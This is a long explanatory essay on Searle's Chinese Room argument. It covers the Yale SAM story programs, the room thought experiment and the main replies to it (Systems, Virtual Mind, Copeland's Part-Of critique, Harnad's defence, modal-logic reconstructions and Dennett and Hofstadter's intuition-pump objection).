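# Searle's Chinese Room: whether the argument is sound, and why it persuades

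## The Chinese Room and the claim it attacks

The Chinese room is a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025). In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself alone in a room, answering written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding any Chinese. He concluded that a computer does not understand language, or anything else, merely because it runs the right program. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether the argument is any good, and people on the same side often disagree about why.

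Searle attacked a claim he called strong AI, that running the right program is enough for a computer to understand and have other mental states. He contrasted it with weak AI, the claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, which he did not object to. A psychologist relies only on weak AI when she writes a theory of memory as a program and runs it to check whether it makes the same mistakes as people.

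### The story programs at Yale

Searle's example came from Yale, where Roger Schank, Robert Abelson and their colleagues were writing programs that answered questions about short stories, including SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism. A script is a stored outline of a routine situation, such as taking a bus or eating in a restaurant. In one input story from Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* (1975), John goes to a restaurant, a hostess seats him and gives him a menu, he orders lobster, is served quickly, leaves a large tip and goes. The story contains no sentence about John eating anything, but SAM produced the answer "Lobster" when asked what he ate and "Probably" when asked whether he enjoyed it.

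The missing step came from the restaurant script. SAM stored the script as a chain of actions and states, each making the next possible. The customer gets a menu, orders, eats, gets the check, pays and leaves. The program matched each sentence of the story to a step in the chain and filled in the steps between, so it added eating the lobster to its record between the order and the tip. For "why" questions it used a small hierarchy of goals, with eating at the top and being seated, ordering and paying below. When asked why the hostess gave John a menu, SAM moved from that act to the next goal and answered that John could then order. Another rule picked out the interesting part of a question. A menu always arrives in the restaurant script, but the person who brings it varies. When asked whether the waiter had brought the menu, SAM therefore answered that the hostess had. The program had almost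 no information beyond its scripts. Lehnert admits that a question like why John walked to the restaurant needs information the script does not contain.

The Yale group's claims for its programs varied in strength. In *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, Schank and Abelson wrote of "understanding programs" and said that if all stories were made of scripts, SAM could understand any story for which it had the knowledge. Lehnert wrote more mildly that SAM "models processes in story understanding", which a believer in weak AI could accept. Searle attributes two claims to the partisans of strong AI, that the machine literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand stories, but he adds in a note that he is not saying Schank himself is committed to either. Searle could draw on plainer statements from others. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI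 research, had written in 1963 that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as the human kind. John McCarthy, another founder, wrote in 1979 that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle was therefore attacking a view that leading researchers had stated, though the Yale programs are better taken as his worked example of strong AI than as a statement of its doctrine.

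### The man in the room

Searle proposes testing any theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if one's own mind worked as all minds do according to the theory. He applies this test to Schank's program by imagining himself in the computer's place, a role this report calls the operator.

1. The operator, who reads English but no Chinese, receives a batch of Chinese writing. He is not even confident that he could tell it from Japanese, or from meaningless squiggles. The people outside the room call this batch "a script".
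2. He receives a second batch of Chinese, with rules in English for correlating it with the first. The rules pick out the symbols entirely by their shapes. The people outside call this batch "a story".
3. He receives a third batch and more English rules, which tell him what Chinese shapes to hand back in response. The people outside call this batch "questions", the shapes he hands back "answers", and the English rules "the program".

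The operator knows none of these names. After a while he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that no reader can tell his answers from a native speaker's. Searle thus grants his opponents a far more capable program than those built at Yale.

The same people also send in stories and questions in English, and the operator answers those too. From outside, the two sets of answers are equally good. A story that Searle uses to explain Schank's work shows how differently the operator produces them. A man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked in English whether the man ate the hamburger, the operator says no, because he knows what a burned hamburger is and can guess why someone would leave it. Asked in Chinese, he gives the right answer by matching shapes and copying out other shapes, without knowing that the story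 involves food.

Against the first claim, Searle argues that the operator understands nothing of the Chinese stories and that a computer running the same program has nothing the operator lacks, so the computer understands nothing either. Against the second, he argues that the program does not explain human understanding, because in the room the program runs without any understanding. He is more careful on this second point than his reputation suggests. He does not claim to have disproved that people understand English by running some program of their own, but says that nobody has given a reason to believe it.

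Some of Searle's listeners had objected that understanding comes in degrees and kinds. Searle agrees that it does. He understands stories fully in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. His argument relies only on the clear cases, English and Chinese.

### Programs carried out by hand

The man in Searle's room can stand in for a computer because a person can carry out a program by hand. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a program written in ordinary language that a person follows with pencil and paper. His example was a program for playing chess. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the person running it need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols on the page are chess moves.

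Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained the electronic computer by comparing it to a human computer, a clerk who has unlimited paper and calculates by fixed rules from a book, which he may not depart from. A digital computer has three corresponding parts. The store replaces the paper and the book, the executive unit carries out the individual operations, and the control makes sure that the machine follows the instructions in the right order. In Searle's room, the Chinese batches and the rulebook are the store, and the operator acts as both the executive unit and the control.

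Turing also argued that, speed aside, one digital computer with enough storage and a suitable program can do the work of any other. A person with enough paper and time could likewise carry out the steps of any program, so the thought experiment applies to more than SAM. If it applied only to SAM, better programs would long ago have left it with only historical interest. Searle says that his argument does not depend on the details of Schank's program, and he extends its conclusion to every simulation of human mental life on a Turing machine, Turing's abstract model of a computer.

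Before Searle, Anatoly Mickevich had also used people acting as a computer to argue against thinking machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his 1961 Russian story "The Game", written under the name A. Dneprov. In it, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, each doing a little binary arithmetic and passing the result to a neighbour. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero takes this as proof that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

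The Turing test comes from the same 1950 paper. Turing begins with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. He then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often. In the version now called the Turing test, a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its written conversation from a person's. Turing expected that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

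Searle's operator passes this test in Chinese, so if Searle is right about him, passing does not guarantee understanding. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and offered his game as a replacement, so Searle's conclusion does not quite contradict him. Searle thinks the original question is meaningful and that the replacement changes the subject.

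### Symbols, meanings and roles

Much of the dispute is about the difference between syntax and semantics. Syntax is the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them by shape alone, while semantics is what symbols mean or refer to. Someone who knows no English can still handle the word "lobster" syntactically, by counting its seven letters or copying it out whenever a rule calls for it. Someone who knows that the word stands for an animal with claws knows some of its semantics. Searle's example is a computer that types "4" when someone enters "2 plus 2 equals?". In his view, the machine has no idea that the "4" means four, or that it means anything.

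Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". The term has no special connection with doing things on purpose. A belief that John ate the lobster has intentionality because it is about John and the lobster. Searle contrasts such states with vague anxiety that has no object and so lacks intentionality. He often states his conclusion as the claim that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality.

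Strong AI draws support from functionalism, a more general theory of the mind. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states to a doorstop, which is a doorstop because of what it does and can be made of wood, rubber or brick. On this view, pain is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature wince and pull away, so a Martian with no neurons could be in pain if something inside it played that role.

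Computationalism is the form of functionalism that takes the relevant role to be information processing. A computationalist might say, for instance, that understanding the lobster story is going through the right sequence of steps from the story to the answers, whether neurons or transistors carry them out. If so, anything that goes through those steps understands the story, including a computer. Searle replies that he could go through the steps himself without understanding anything.

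### What Searle grants

Searle holds that machines can think, though popular accounts often report the opposite. Near the end of the paper, he says that human beings are machines that think, and that an artificial machine could think too if its makers duplicated whatever in the brain produces thought, perhaps with quite different chemistry. He also accepts that a digital computer could think, if the phrase covers anything that can correctly be described as running a program, since people fit that description too. He denies only that something could think *solely* because it is a computer running the right program. His reasons for giving the brain special standing belong to his positive theory of mind, which one can reject while accepting his negative conclusion.

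He also sets no limit on how well a computer may behave. The thought experiment assumes answers as good as a native speaker's, so greater capability alone cannot refute it. Searle even allows that if engineers built a robot whose behaviour matched a human's over a wide range, it would be rational to attribute a mind to it, as long as one knew nothing more about it. He would stop attributing a mind to it on learning that a formal program accounted for everything it did.

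### Publication, and two arguments to judge

Searle's paper appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints responses alongside its main articles, with twenty-seven commentaries and his replies. He returned to the argument in his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*. In January 1990, *Scientific American* brought it to a wider public by printing an article by Searle and an opposing one by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. By then the literature was very large. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 1991 the computer scientist Pat Hayes had defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle. Searle was still defending the argument in 2010, and by then he stated its conclusion in terms of consciousness as well as intentionality. Kuhn (2025) reports in *John Searle (1932-2025)* that he died on 17 September 2025.

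An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. "Every lobster is a mammal, and every mammal has fur, so every lobster has fur" is valid but not sound, because lobsters are not mammals. A critic of Searle can therefore deny that his conclusion follows, or deny one of his premises. Neither objection would show that computers understand, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion.

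Searle offers two arguments under the name "Chinese room argument". The room argument starts from a single case, the operator who runs the program but understands no Chinese, and infers that strong AI is false. The syntax argument, from the 1984 book, does not require the room. It has three general premises: programs are formal, minds have contents, and form does not suffice for content. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the thought experiment is usually read as support for the third premise. Even so, either argument could fail without the other failing. If the operator's ignorance proves nothing about computers, a defender of the syntax argument can look for other grounds for the third premise. If the syntax argument has a false premise, the operator may still be a counterexample to strong AI, provided that what is true of him is true of the computer he replaces.

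## Whether anything follows from the man's failure to understand

The Chinese Room argument can be stated in three lines. The wording follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where "computing system" means anything, human or not, that can run a program.

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any computing system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
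2. I could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The word "thereby" rules out understanding that comes from anything other than running the program. If the operator learned some Chinese from a colleague during his breaks, that would not support strong AI, which is a claim about what running the program does by itself.

The argument as stated is valid. The operator can run a program, so he is a computing system, and premise 1 implies that if strong AI is true, he will understand Chinese when he runs this one. According to premise 2, he can run it without understanding Chinese. Many of Searle's critics accept premise 2 but doubt that a believer in strong AI has to accept premise 1.

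### Who has to understand

Premise 1 can mean that whatever carries out the program's steps comes to understand Chinese. It can also mean, more loosely, that someone or something comes to understand Chinese when the program runs.

If the premise is about whatever carries out the steps, the argument works, but against the view that this component understands Chinese, which few people need to hold. The man corresponds to only part of a computer, since the rulebook and papers serve as its memory. Someone can think that a programmed computer understands Chinese without thinking that any one part of it does. The philosopher Georges Rey made this point in 1986, calling the man just the system's central processing unit, the component that executes instructions.

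If premise 1 is only that some understanding comes to exist, a believer in strong AI has to accept it, but premise 2 no longer conflicts with it. For them to conflict, Searle would need to show that the program could run without *anything* coming to understand Chinese, and the operator can speak only for himself. The argument looks convincing when readers take premise 1 in this loose sense, which strong AI requires, and premise 2 as a claim about the operator, which seems obviously true. But if both premises are about the same thing, either strong AI doesn't require the first or the second isn't obviously true.

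The ambiguity between computer and program predates Searle's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Schank credited his group's computer with understanding in the title of a 1978 paper, but credited the program, SAM, in the text. Searle moves from the man to the machine in one sentence of his 1980 paper, where he writes that in the Chinese case "the computer is me" and that any other computer has nothing more than he has. That is true only if the rulebook and the papers are irrelevant or count as parts of him.

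Searle put the point differently when he answered his commentators. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports him as saying that running a program could not be *constitutive* of intentionality, because an agent could run the program and still lack the right kind of intentionality. Running the program is constitutive of understanding if there is nothing more to understanding than running it, just as there is nothing more to being a bachelor than being an unmarried man. This helps Searle in one respect, because a single possible exception refutes such a claim. But his exception is an agent who runs the program, so he still needs a reason to think that the agent is the one who ought to understand.

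### The cleaner and the pyjamas

In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, the philosopher Jack Copeland finds the fault in the inference itself. He calls the operator Joe Soap and treats the system as a second character in the story. Searle's argument, as Copeland sets it out, has one premise, that no amount of symbol manipulation by Joe enables Joe to understand the Chinese. It concludes that no amount of symbol manipulation by Joe enables the *system* to understand the Chinese.

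Copeland compares this with an argument of the same form: Bill the cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, therefore the company he works for has never sold pyjamas to Korea. The premise can be true and the conclusion false, because the company may sell pyjamas to Korea without Bill's involvement. Inferring that the system doesn't understand Chinese because Joe doesn't is invalid for the same reason. Joe is only one part of the system, and Copeland asks why anyone should consult him about what the whole understands. Asking the system wouldn't settle the matter either, because it would reply in fluent Chinese that it understands, and the dispute is about whether to believe such replies.

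Copeland claims no more than this. He does not say that the system understands Chinese, and he thinks Searle's conclusion is true of SAM. Someone can believe that no computer will ever understand anything and still agree with Copeland that Joe's ignorance does not prove it.

In *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead But Not Yet Buried* (2004), the computer scientist Robert Damper objects to a later version of the comparison, in which the operator has no taxable assets in Japan but his organisation may have some. Damper points out that a company can own assets because company law creates it as a proxy for a person, and no law does anything similar for the room. He is right about companies, but his objection does not repair Searle's inference. If understanding differs from owning assets in a way that makes it safe to reason from the operator to the system, Searle has to state and defend that difference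 as a further premise.

### The Systems Reply

Copeland's criticism resembles a bolder one, the Systems Reply, which Searle had already heard at Berkeley and discussed in his 1980 paper. According to this reply, the man does not understand the story, but he is part of a system that does. The system also includes a ledger of rules, scratch paper, pencils and banks of Chinese symbols.

Many philosophers and AI researchers have defended some version of this, including Hofstadter, whose version is discussed in the next section. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave an especially strong version, arguing that a system with the apparent capacity to understand Chinese would have to understand it, and that Searle contradicts himself by describing a machine that speaks Chinese without understanding it. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, made a related argument in 1988. She argued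 that the brain is the causal basis of a person's understanding of English, but that it is a category mistake to say the brain itself understands English. If she is right, it is the same mistake to look for understanding in a component of the room.

Searle finds the systems reply so implausible that he is embarrassed to answer it. The man does not understand Chinese, yet the man together with some bits of paper is supposed to, and Searle thinks only someone in the grip of an ideology could find that plausible. This only reports his disbelief, and in 1984 the philosopher David Cole devised a case to show that such disbelief is weak evidence. Cole imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious and knows all about how it squirts chemicals at its neighbours. The neurons would find it incredible that their joint activity produced somebody who understands English. Even if they also thought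 only in Chinese, it would not follow that Cole understands no English.

Searle's better objection is that the Systems Reply begs the question. He says its defenders credit the system with understanding only because it has the right inputs and outputs and a program that leads from one to the other. That amounts to passing the Turing test, and Searle disputes that passing is enough. The objection succeeds against Kurzweil, who infers real understanding from its appearance. Copeland agrees with Searle about this, but his own criticism survives because he makes no claim about what the system understands. Damper thinks the two criticisms differ only slightly, since the Systems Reply can be read as claiming that understanding *could* belong to the whole system. But the difference between "does" and "could" determines who has the burden of proof. Searle set out to refute strong AI, so he must show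 that the system could not understand.

Searle also argues that the Systems Reply would put minds in absurd places. If an input, an output and a program in between are enough for understanding, then his stomach may understand too, since at some level of description it processes information. Someone might object that a stomach takes in food, whereas the room takes in information. Searle answers that, from the operator's point of view, the Chinese contains no information either, only squiggles. But believers in strong AI claim only that the right program produces understanding, not that every program does, and digestion is not much like answering questions. Searle needs the further claim that observers are free to interpret a stomach as running any program they like, which raises a separate issue about what it is to run a program.

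### The man who memorises everything

In his main answer to the Systems Reply, Searle has the operator memorise the ledger and the banks of symbols and do all the calculations in his head. The operator can now work outdoors. Everything in the system is now in him, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that the system does not understand Chinese either, "because the system is just a part of him".

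The change looks fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with a 1998 case from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which a man named Otto has lost his memory and relies on a notebook instead. If Otto can regain the ability to recall things by writing information in a notebook, then Searle should be able to acquire the system's abilities by memorizing its notebooks.

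Copeland accepts that the new story yields a valid argument, but only because it brings in two further premises:

- The system is part of the operator.
- If the operator cannot understand Chinese, then no part of him can.

Copeland calls the general form of the second one the Part-Of principle: if someone cannot do something, no part of that person can do it. Searle relies on this principle without arguing for it. It plainly doesn't hold for every verb, since a man cannot fit into a shoebox but his foot can. Copeland wanted a counterexample closer to thinking.

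He imagines that AI researchers have kidnapped a man and wired his head to a keyboard and a screen. They have imprinted a program on a small area of his cortex, which has so much spare capacity that none of his faculties are damaged. The program proves theorems of tense logic, the branch of logic that deals with statements about what was or will be the case. It works very well when the researchers type in formulas, but the man doesn't understand the symbols he sees on the screen. Part of him can therefore prove theorems that he can't prove himself.

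Searle might insist that the captive *can* prove the theorems, since part of him is doing so. But the captive sincerely denies it. If his denial counts for nothing, then the operator's denial that he understands Chinese should count for nothing too, and the room argument depends on that denial. (Whether people are always right about what they understand is a further question, for a later section.)

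A more promising defence is that understanding is different from proving theorems. Searle would presumably say that the patch of cortex produces proofs without understanding them. In that case the captive's example shows only that a part can do something the whole person cannot. Copeland doubts that Searle can limit the principle to understanding. He thinks it fails for any ability, provided that some subsystem has the ability and its output passes straight to the outside world. He imagines the researchers getting the man's liver to work like a brain, with its own input and output. He adds that Searle cannot reserve the word "understand" for whole people, because Searle has written that he finds nothing odd in saying that his brain understands English.

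The liver example is a stronger objection than the patch of cortex, because Searle's own theory supports it. He holds that anything with the same causal powers as a brain can understand. Suppose surgeons gave an English speaker a second working brain, taken from a Chinese speaker and wired to its own keyboard. On Searle's view, part of that man would understand Chinese, while the man himself would not, judging by his answers when asked in the usual way. So the Part-Of principle is false even of understanding. Searle can still reply that a memorised program is nothing like a second brain, but that assumes the conclusion he was trying to prove.

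Damper dismisses the captive as wildly imaginative and totally implausible. But a counterexample to a general principle only has to be possible, so implausibility doesn't count against it as it would against a prediction. The man who memorises a whole Chinese-speaking program is hardly more realistic, and Damper also puts Searle's story in the same class.

Searle considers the idea that the man who has memorised everything contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replies that the two are not even remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He adds that the Chinese subsystem is really just the part of the English one that follows English rules for moving meaningless symbols about. This accurately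 describes how things look to the English speaker. But Searle's critics were asking whether there is another point of view in the man's head, and his description of the Chinese subsystem assumes that there is not.

Other critics reject the premise that the system becomes part of the operator. Cole in 1984 and Ned Block in 1998 argued that a man who memorised the program would not turn into the system. He would be more like someone with multiple personalities, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head, neither of whom knows the other's language. John Haugeland says Searle has merely imagined consciously carrying out, in his own mind, the operations that are supposed to produce another mind. On Haugeland's view, how the first mind understands those operations is irrelevant.

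Damper thinks the man might understand something. As a boy, Damper learned his multiplication tables by rote, and the more he used them to solve problems, the more he felt he understood multiplication. Perhaps someone who used the Chinese rules for years would also come to feel that he understood Chinese. But Damper points out that a schoolchild has a teacher to help him engage with the problem, whereas the man in the room does not even know that he is answering questions. Without some link between the symbols and what they refer to, such as hamburgers, practice would make him faster, but it is hard to see how it would teach him what the symbols mean.

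### A mind that is neither the man nor the system

A different reply, now called the Virtual Mind Reply, gives up the claim that the system understands. It holds that a running program can create a new agent, distinct from both the operator and the whole system, and that if anyone understands the Chinese, it is that agent. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, suggested this reply when Searle's paper first appeared, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher.

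As a rough analogy, one video game can contain a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English. The console that runs the game does not take on either character's traits. Defenders of the Virtual Mind Reply draw the same distinction between a mind and the machinery that realises it. For them the claim at issue is the loose reading of premise 1, that running the program creates some understanding of Chinese. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who took up the idea in 1989, wrote that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", meaning two minds that exist at once in the same place and share nothing. Chalmers similarly argues that the operator, whom he calls a "demon", keeps the causal process going, but that the demon's experiences have no bearing on whether the process gives rise to other experiences.

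Cole developed the reply most fully, in papers of 1991 and 1994. He first complains that Searle hardly describes the conversation. Schank's programs answered a few questions about what other people did in restaurants, but a program that could pass an unrestricted Turing test would also have to answer questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies would not depend on Searle's height or breakfast, or on his beliefs, memories or personality, apart from his willingness to work hard. So *if* running the program creates someone who understands Chinese, that someone is not Searle.

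Cole then adds a second language, to show that the someone is not the system either.

1. Suppose that one program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean.
2. The Chinese answers express one set of memories, beliefs and desires, and the Korean answers express quite another. Whoever answers in Chinese denies knowing any Korean, and whoever answers in Korean denies knowing any Chinese.
3. No single mind can both know Korean and not know it. If there are minds behind these answers, there are two.
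4. There is only one operator and only one system. Two different minds cannot both be identical with either of them, and nothing favours one mind over the other. So neither mind is the operator, and neither is the system.

This avoids the strange idea that a man and some paper jointly understand Chinese. It also makes it irrelevant whether the operator memorises the rulebook, because moving the papers into his head would not turn three sets of memories into one.

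Cole's argument depends on the "if" in step 3. A novelist could write letters from a Chinese widow and a Korean student, each ignorant of the other's language, and nobody would conclude that the widow and the student exist. Cole can reply that the novelist's own mind composes the letters, whereas the operator composes nothing. But Searle holds that whatever intentionality a computer appears to have is in the minds of those who program it and those who use it. On that view, the programmers correspond to the novelist. The comparison works well for SAM, whose programmers wrote the restaurant script themselves. It is harder to apply to a program that can talk about anything, since its programmers will never have thought of most of what it says. Cole's argument shows that the operator's ignorance is no evidence against the existence of the Chinese and Korean speakers, though it does not show that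 they exist.

### Harnad's defence, and an experiment

Some of Searle's defenders know all this and still accept his argument. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1993), in *Artificial Life*, describes himself as one of a tiny minority, "possibly as few as two", who think the argument absolutely right. He bases his version on the computationalist idea that the hardware does not matter, which he calls implementation-independence.

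1. If computationalism is true, everything that runs the right program has the same mental states, whatever it is made of.
2. By memorising the rules and applying them, Searle could become one of the things that run the program.
3. Searle would not understand Chinese.
4. So a computer running the same program does not understand Chinese either, or at least not because of the program.

This version is strong because a computationalist cannot answer it by saying that the computer has some physical advantage over the man, who runs the program and understands nothing. Harnad allows that the computer might have one. Perhaps something about silicon makes it understand Chinese, and nobody could find out for certain without being the computer. But then its understanding would depend on the silicon and not on the program alone, so computationalism would be false anyway.

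The weak point is step 3, because the computationalist can reply that the program produces the same mental states in Searle's head as in the computer, but that they are not *Searle's* mental states. Harnad anticipates this reply. He admits that he cannot prove that no second mind would arise, or even that Searle himself would not come to understand the symbols, but he thinks either outcome very unlikely. He says that multiple personality ordinarily results from early child abuse, and that memorising meaningless symbols is about as plausible a cause of it as of clairvoyance. According to Damper, Harnad elsewhere calls such speculations "heroics" and says they show only that the room argument is not a proof.

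Harnad has thus replaced a deductive argument with a judgement of probability, and that judgement is less secure than he makes it sound. People who memorise things do not usually acquire a second mind, but nobody has ever memorised a program that could keep up a correspondence for a lifetime, as Harnad's test requires. A computationalist also expects a mind wherever such a program runs, so being told that a second mind in Searle's head would be extraordinary gives him no new reason to doubt it. Harnad has a stronger case if he asks for positive evidence. Anyone who asserts that the second mind exists can cite only the Chinese answers, and so begs the question as Kurzweil did.

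Like Harnad, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds the idea extravagant. In 2002 he imagined a room the size of India, with Indians doing the processing, and found it very implausible that carrying out the program could involve "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" that made no difference to the consciousness of the people doing the work. "Disembodied" is not quite fair, because defenders of virtual minds think the understanding depends on the physical activity of those people, much as a game character depends on the console. Penrose's example is still a good test of how much a reader is prepared to believe, but the same reasoning would presumably count against Cole's own understanding, which his neurons don't share.

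Christian Kaernbach tried to settle the question by experiment in 2005. His participants learned the rules of a finite field, a small closed system of numbers with its own addition and multiplication, but with letters in place of the numbers. They worked from a table at first and eventually memorized the rules, like Searle's man when he leaves the room and works from memory. They reported no idea of what the letters stood for. To look for knowledge they might have had without being aware of it, Kaernbach compared the pattern of their reaction times with that of a control group who knew about the arithmetic. The two patterns were quite similar, but he could explain the similarity by the load on memory and by the way one response primes the next, so he found no evidence of hidden understanding.

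This is decent evidence that people can memorize rules for using symbols without learning what the symbols mean, which defenders of the Virtual Mind Reply never denied. It is weak evidence against virtual minds, because those defenders don't expect one to arise from a small table of letters, just as Searle doesn't expect such a table to pass the Turing test.

### Versions in modal logic

Premise 2 is about what Searle *could* do, since he never memorised such a program. Some philosophers have therefore restated the argument in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, to see exactly what it requires.

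*Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments* (Mulder and Muller, 2023) describes a version of Searle's argument that Damper published in 2006. Damper used the philosopher Roy Sorensen's general pattern for thought experiments that refute a theory by describing a possibility it rules out. In the lines below, □ means "necessarily", ◇ means "possibly", ¬ means "not", and A □→ B means "if A were the case, B would be the case".

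1. S
2. S → □I
3. (I ∧ C) □→ W
4. ¬◇W
5. ◇C

S stands for strong AI, C for the situation in which Searle runs the program by hand and answers like a native speaker, and W for Searle's understanding Chinese. I concerns the implementation of the Chinese program, and to fit the story it has to be the claim that whatever implements the program understands Chinese. Line 4 also makes sense only if W means understanding Chinese *by running the program*, since Searle could have learned Chinese in another way.

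Sorensen believed that nobody could consistently accept all five lines of such a pattern. Searle gives up line 1. Damper's version is useful for sorting Searle's critics by the line they give up instead. Those who think no human could carry out the program reject line 5. Defenders of the Systems Reply can reject line 2 or line 3, depending on the wording of I, because they do not think strong AI implies that *Searle* would understand anything.

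Mulder and Muller discovered that the five lines are consistent. On David Lewis's standard theory of "if it were" statements, "if A were the case, B would be" is true when B holds in the A-worlds (possible worlds where A is true) most similar to ours. The statement is also vacuously true when no A-world is similar enough to ours to be worth considering. Suppose that every world in which a man runs a Chinese-speaking program by hand is that remote. Then line 3 is vacuously true, it does not follow that W is possible, and line 4 contradicts nothing. To restore the contradiction, Mulder and Muller add the premise that if A is possible, and B would be the case if A were, then B is possible too. Most people would readily accept this premise, but it is not a truth of logic, so a critic who thinks the memorising man is too far-fetched to reason about can reject it.

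Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, attacks the argument more directly. He describes the room in six statements, from the occupant's ignorance of Chinese to answers that match a fluent speaker's. In these terms, Searle argues that if all six could be true together, syntax is not sufficient for mental content, and that they could be. Shaffer splits the conditional into two claims, that if the story is possible, the occupant lacks a Chinese speaker's mental states, and that if the occupant lacks those states, syntax is not sufficient for mental content. He accepts the claim about the occupant but rejects the step from the occupant to syntax in general, which is close to the step Copeland rejected.

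Shaffer thinks the usual forms of the Systems Reply beg the question, so he looks for an objection that does not assert that anything in the room understands Chinese. He describes a possible world just like ours except perhaps for one law of nature, by which meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of syntax, much as liquidity emerges in our world. In that world, the man in the room might understand nothing because his syntax was not rich enough, even though richer syntax would produce understanding. Searle has given no reason to think such a world is impossible, and Shaffer adds that it may be our own.

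Shaffer's argument is ingenious, but Searle lets his opponents choose the program. If the rulebook is too poor for meaning to emerge, they can supply a richer one, and Searle will memorise it and report that he still understands nothing. Shaffer would then have to say either that Searle is mistaken or that the understanding has emerged somewhere other than in Searle, and these are the replies he hoped to improve on.

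Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, answers that Shaffer has misinterpreted the modal scope of a major premise and that Searle does not make the logical error Shaffer describes. "Syntax is not sufficient for meaning" could mean that there is no possible world in which syntax gives rise to meaning, and Shaffer's world is a counterexample to that. It could also mean only that in at least one possible world there is syntax without meaning. Shaffer's world does not contradict this weaker claim, which is all Searle needs against people who think that understanding simply *consists* in running the right program. He would need more against people who think only that, given the actual laws of nature, running the right program produces understanding. Even the weaker claim requires a world in which the program runs and nothing at all understands Chinese, whereas the story of the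 room describes only a world in which the operator does not understand it.

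## Dennett's and Hofstadter's objections to the thought experiment

The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter both accept a version of the Systems Reply, but their more distinctive objection is to the story itself. They think its details lead readers to conclude that there is no understanding in the room, and that anyone who pictured the room accurately would be much less sure.

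### The intuition pump

Dennett calls a story of this kind an "intuition pump". The reader pictures a scene, reacts strongly to it, and treats the reaction as evidence for a general claim. That reaction depends heavily on which details the storyteller makes vivid. In Searle's story, the vivid part is a man, much like the reader, who has no idea what he is writing. The rulebook would have to contain nearly everything that makes the answers good, but Searle says little about it except that it is in English.

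Dennett (1980), in *The milk of human intentionality*, was one of the original commentators on Searle's paper. As Damper reports, he suggested that the man who memorises the program might really be two people in one body, or an English speaker engulfed by another person who understands Chinese. Hofstadter, in his own commentary, accused Searle of getting readers to identify with a non-human that he passes off as a human, since no human could work with the speed and power required. In 1981 they reprinted Searle's paper in their anthology *The Mind's I*, with "Reflections" that Hofstadter apparently wrote for both of them. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, called these the definitive diagnosis of how the room works and added an argument about speed. In his 2013 book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, he still judged Searle's argument fallacious and misleading.

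Calling the Chinese Room an "intuition pump" does not refute it. Dennett and Hofstadter's own book, *The Mind's I*, is full of fantastic stories, and they say in it that thought experiments may help to answer conceptual questions. Searle himself calls the room a parable that reminds people of an obvious truth about syntax. To turn the label into an objection, Dennett and Hofstadter have to show that readers are reacting to a detail that has no bearing on whether anything in the room understands.

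### Hofstadter's five settings

Hofstadter looks for such details by varying them. He imagines a generator of thought experiments with five knobs. One selects the material, such as neurons, water pipes, or toilet paper and stones. Another sets how finely the simulation copies a brain, from the particles inside atoms up to concepts and ideas. The other three control the size of the simulation, the size and nature of the "demon" that carries it out, and the demon's speed. Searle's room is one combination of settings, and Hofstadter compares it with two others.

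| Setting | Searle's room | Haugeland's demon | The enlarged brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Paper and symbols | Neurons and chemicals | Neurons and chemicals |
| Level of detail | Concepts and ideas | Firing of neurons | Firing of neurons |
| Size of simulation | A room | A brain | The Earth |
| Demon | Human-sized | Tiny | Human-sized |
| Speed | One step every few seconds | Fast enough to keep up with a brain | A human pace |
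| Searle's verdict | No understanding | Understanding | None given |

Hofstadter adds that readers could instead take the viewpoint of the Chinese speaker the program simulates, and he supposes that this speaker is a woman. The man says in English that he understands nothing, while the woman says in Chinese that she understands perfectly well. Searle believes the man and disregards the woman. Hofstadter thinks most readers do the same because the man is their size, speaks their language and works at about their speed, whereas the woman produces perhaps one answer a century, in what look to them like squiggles.

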